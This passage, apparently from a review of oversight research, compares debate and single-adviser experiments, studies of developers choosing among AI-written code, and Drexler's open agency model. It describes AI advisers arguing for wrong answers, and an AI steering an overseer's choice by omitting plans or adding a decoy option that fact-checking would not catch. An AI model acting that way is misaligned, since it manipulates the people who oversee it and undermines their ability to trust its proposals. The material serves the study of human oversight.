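In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. They asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments, and chose participants so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy. Accuracy rose significantly after debates, from 41.3% to 57.6%, but not after consultancies.

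| Experiment | Who argued | Final accuracy, one answer argued | Final accuracy, both answers argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% |

The experiment in the last row is good evidence that people learned something from debates, but not good evidence that debates beat consultancies. The published percentages suggest groups of about 80 and 90 people, and a 9-point difference between groups that small could easily arise by chance. The debate group also started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve.

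Accuracy of 58% on questions with two answers would also be far too low for approving anything important. Confidence helped a little in identifying correct judgments here too. When Carro and colleagues pooled people who judged debates alone with those about to discuss them in groups, accuracy was 61% overall and 74% among people at least 75% confident. Group accuracy, measured by majority vote on separate judgments, rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussing the debate with each other afterwards hardly changed people's accuracy.

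GPT-4's poor arguments for wrong answers were a safeguard that stronger models have removed. Debate still seems to have an advantage with these models, but the table can't show a trend because the questions and evidence differed as much as the models did. None of the experiments used a leading model from 2026. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which every method worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger, although debate did best.

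AI judges are not an obvious replacement for people. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant.

### When the AI is usually right

In all of these consultancies, the researchers made the adviser argue for the wrong answer about half the time. This is a useful worst case, but an AI that chooses its own answer is usually right more than half the time, which greatly changes the comparison.

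In the figures published by Rahman and colleagues, people ended up right 84% of the time when the single adviser argued for the right answer and 37% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. If people kept responding this way, one argued answer would match debate's 70% accuracy once the AI was right in about 70% of cases. If the AI were right 90% of the time, people who heard one argued answer would be right 79% of the time, while people who accepted every answer without reading the arguments would be right 90% of the time.

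This calculation assumes that neither format would work better with a better AI, which may be wrong. It still shows that debate protects people from an adviser that is often wrong or dishonest, but can reduce accuracy when the adviser is reliable. An overseer who doesn't know which kind of adviser they have can't choose a format from average accuracy alone. They may also care much more about rare serious mistakes than about the average.

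In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested the more realistic case. They gave 192 people four questions each about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the AI, GPT-3.5, was usually but not always right. Its answer was right for three of each person's four questions. Everyone could question the AI freely, and half first read an AI-written argument for each of the two possible answers.

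People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the AI alone. Their accuracy did not improve significantly more than the others' did. Reading both arguments did help when the AI's own answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. People who read both also moved less towards the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Similarly, a dissenting adviser on a panel weakened the effect of good advice as well as bad.

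Their final probabilities were worse, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329. This is hard to explain, because they were at least as accurate and less swayed by the AI. Other measures of calibration showed no difference, so the result needs repeating before anyone concludes that two arguments harm calibration.

This experiment is a weaker test of debate than the others. The two arguments didn't respond to each other, so neither could expose the other's mistakes, and GPT-3.5 was already an old model. But the experiment shows how hard it is to catch a mostly reliable adviser's mistakes. Across both groups, people gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught the AI in a contradiction, worked out the answer by asking in several ways, or both.

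In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people long answers from GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. Some also received guidance from the AI on how to check them. The guidance gave no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

### Choosing among AI-written code

Programmers already review AI proposals as part of their daily work. *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports interviews with 14 developers who supervise several AI coding sessions at once. Ten of them had done so more than 30 times. Interviews like these show how people work, but not whether seeing one argued answer or two leads to better decisions.

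Arguments for a single proposal seem to make people more willing to accept it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), developers trusted AI code reviews more when they came with fuller explanations. The fullest explanations took longest to review, but the differences in time were not significant. Outside programming, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that explanations made people more confident, less likely to ask a follow-up question, and more likely to adopt an answer whether it was right or wrong.

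Several proposals might help if people compared them. In *Better Together?*, Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2022) asked 32 software engineers to translate code from Java to Python, alone and with AI translations. Some engineers saw one translation and others saw five. They made fewer errors with AI help than alone, and much of their work shifted from writing code to reviewing it. Varying the number of translations affected how they worked more than varying the quality did. This doesn't show that five translations led to better code than one, and with so few participants the experiment could reliably detect only large differences between the two.

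Weisz and colleagues also explain why standard evaluations of coding models can overstate the value of extra options. The usual measure counts a task as solved if any of k attempts passes the tests, so it measures coverage. Researchers have set k as high as 100, but nobody would read 100 versions of a program to find one that works.

Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, came closer to measuring everything an overseer needs to know. They gave 17 programmers two tasks, each with five AI-written suggestions and a ten-minute limit. One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of the five suggestions was correct. The other was to calculate statistics about dogs, and two of the five suggestions were correct. Eight programmers used an editor that continuously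 displayed the values inside the running program, while the other nine had to run the code themselves.

All eight programmers with the live display judged the suggestions accurately in both tasks. Of the nine without it, three submitted wrong code for the letter task without noticing, and three ran out of time on the dog task while still checking. These differences were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 17 people. On the letter task, the group without the display was, if anything, more confident that the code worked on the examples provided, with a median answer of "strongly agree" compared with "agree" in the other group. Completion times did not differ significantly, though the live display reduced mental effort in some kinds of task.

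Of the three programmers who accepted wrong letter code, one never ran it and the other two tested only one suggestion. None of them saw that other suggestions gave different results for the same string, which would have warned them of a problem. Several suggestions can therefore be useful for checking each other, provided someone runs them on the same input. One of the three also relied on a code comment that incorrectly described ties as being resolved alphabetically. The comment was like a dishonest consultant's argument with no opponent to point out the missing step.

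Ferdowsi and colleagues had no group that saw a single suggestion, so they can't show whether five were better than one. Larger collections of choices record what programmers preferred, which may not be what worked. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a tool that shows two code completions together and records which one the programmer accepts. The tool randomises their order because people may favour a position. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) went further and kept only cases where people had accepted the second completion, because people may accept the first without really looking at the other. If that is common, a second option often adds only the appearance of a choice.

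### Several options with the same mistake

Comparing AI proposals can't reveal a mistake they all share. Suppose the AI writes three plans for moving customer records. The first is fast, the second is cheap and the third causes the least disruption. All three require a complete backup from last night, but that backup is incomplete. The engineer compares speed, cost and disruption because the plans differ in those ways, and may never think about the backup.

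When several suggestions share a mistake, their agreement can look like good evidence. In *Grounded Copilot* (2022), programmers who looked through several suggestions from GitHub's coding assistant seemed to take repetition as a sign that the assistant was more confident. They also tended to anchor on the first information they received. As with panels of AI advisers, agreement is much weaker evidence when the errors are not independent.

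Debate doesn't fully solve this problem. In the experiments, one debater was always defending the right answer. Two copies of the same AI arguing over the fast plan and the cheap plan might both treat an incomplete backup as complete. Neither would question the backup, and the engineer would hear them argue about something less important. The engineer also needs to be able to reject both plans, just as someone checking a face search needs the option to answer "none of these".

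### Steering the choice

Whoever selects the options can influence the decision without making it, most simply by leaving some out. If an AI considers ten plans and shows an engineer only the three that use a particular supplier, that supplier will get the contract whichever plan the engineer chooses.

A decoy is subtler. Suppose the engineer is undecided between plans A and B, and the AI adds plan C:

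| Plan | Downtime | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 hours | £9,000 |
| B | 6 hours | £4,000 |
| C | 3 hours | £9,500 |

Nobody should choose C, because A is both faster and cheaper. But C makes A look like good value, and doesn't do the same for B, which is slower than C. Consumer researchers have often found that such an option draws people towards the one that beats it, though the effect doesn't appear in every kind of choice. An implausible plan might also make the engineer surer of the favourite, as the duds did in the survey experiments. Checking the facts would not reveal the influence, because every figure in the table could be true.

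Even if nobody intends it, an AI trained on which sets of options people approve may learn to produce sets that get approved, whether or not they lead to good decisions.

Khan and colleagues measured this with arguments instead of plans, varying how many drafts the software could choose from when it looked for the most persuasive one. With a single adviser, choosing from more drafts made AI judges less accurate, because it helped advisers defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. With two opposed advisers, it made judges more accurate. This suggests that selecting for persuasiveness can help the judge when each adviser has an opponent, at least when the opponent can quote evidence the other side left out. It doesn't show that an opponent would notice a missing plan or a decoy.

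### Drexler's competing plans

Eric Drexler, a researcher who has worked at the University of Oxford, proposes building this kind of choice into how people use very capable AI. His 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, described general intelligence as a collection of AI services instead of a single agent with its own goals. In a later essay, *The Open Agency Model*, he divides the work into three parts. Generative models write varied plans for achieving a goal, other models criticise the plans and help people select one, and separate agents carry it out within set schedules and budgets.

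One attraction is that the system that writes a plan doesn't carry it out. Most plans are discarded, so a planner has no guarantee that any given plan will be used. Drexler also argues that people need to understand the plans, not how the planners think or communicate. He expects the plans to be easier to understand because they have to specify concrete actions for other agents to take.

That is true, but people can understand every action in a plan and still misjudge its result. The programmer who believed the comment about alphabetical ties could have read every line of the code. The critics in Drexler's scheme are meant to find such problems, and the debate experiments give some reason to think they could, if they have access to the evidence and don't share the planner's mistakes. But those experiments used factual questions with known answers. A critic of a plan has to predict what would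 happen if people adopted it, and nobody learns what would have happened under the rejected plans.

If there are hundreds of plans, people will see only the few that the critics pass on, so the critics would have as much power to steer people as an AI that writes the shortlist itself.

In a reply to the essay, a critic disputes Drexler's claim that such a system's goals would be easy to change because people supply them as prompts. The critic points out that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many parts, yet their goals can be notoriously hard to change. Dividing the work among components is therefore little evidence by itself that the goals would be easy to change, and people would have to examine each concrete design. Another objection is that a planner capable enough to solve the hardest problems might be as hard to trust as a single powerful agent. Separating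 it from the agents that act would limit what it could do directly, but people would still rely on it for plans they couldn't have written and might not be able to check.
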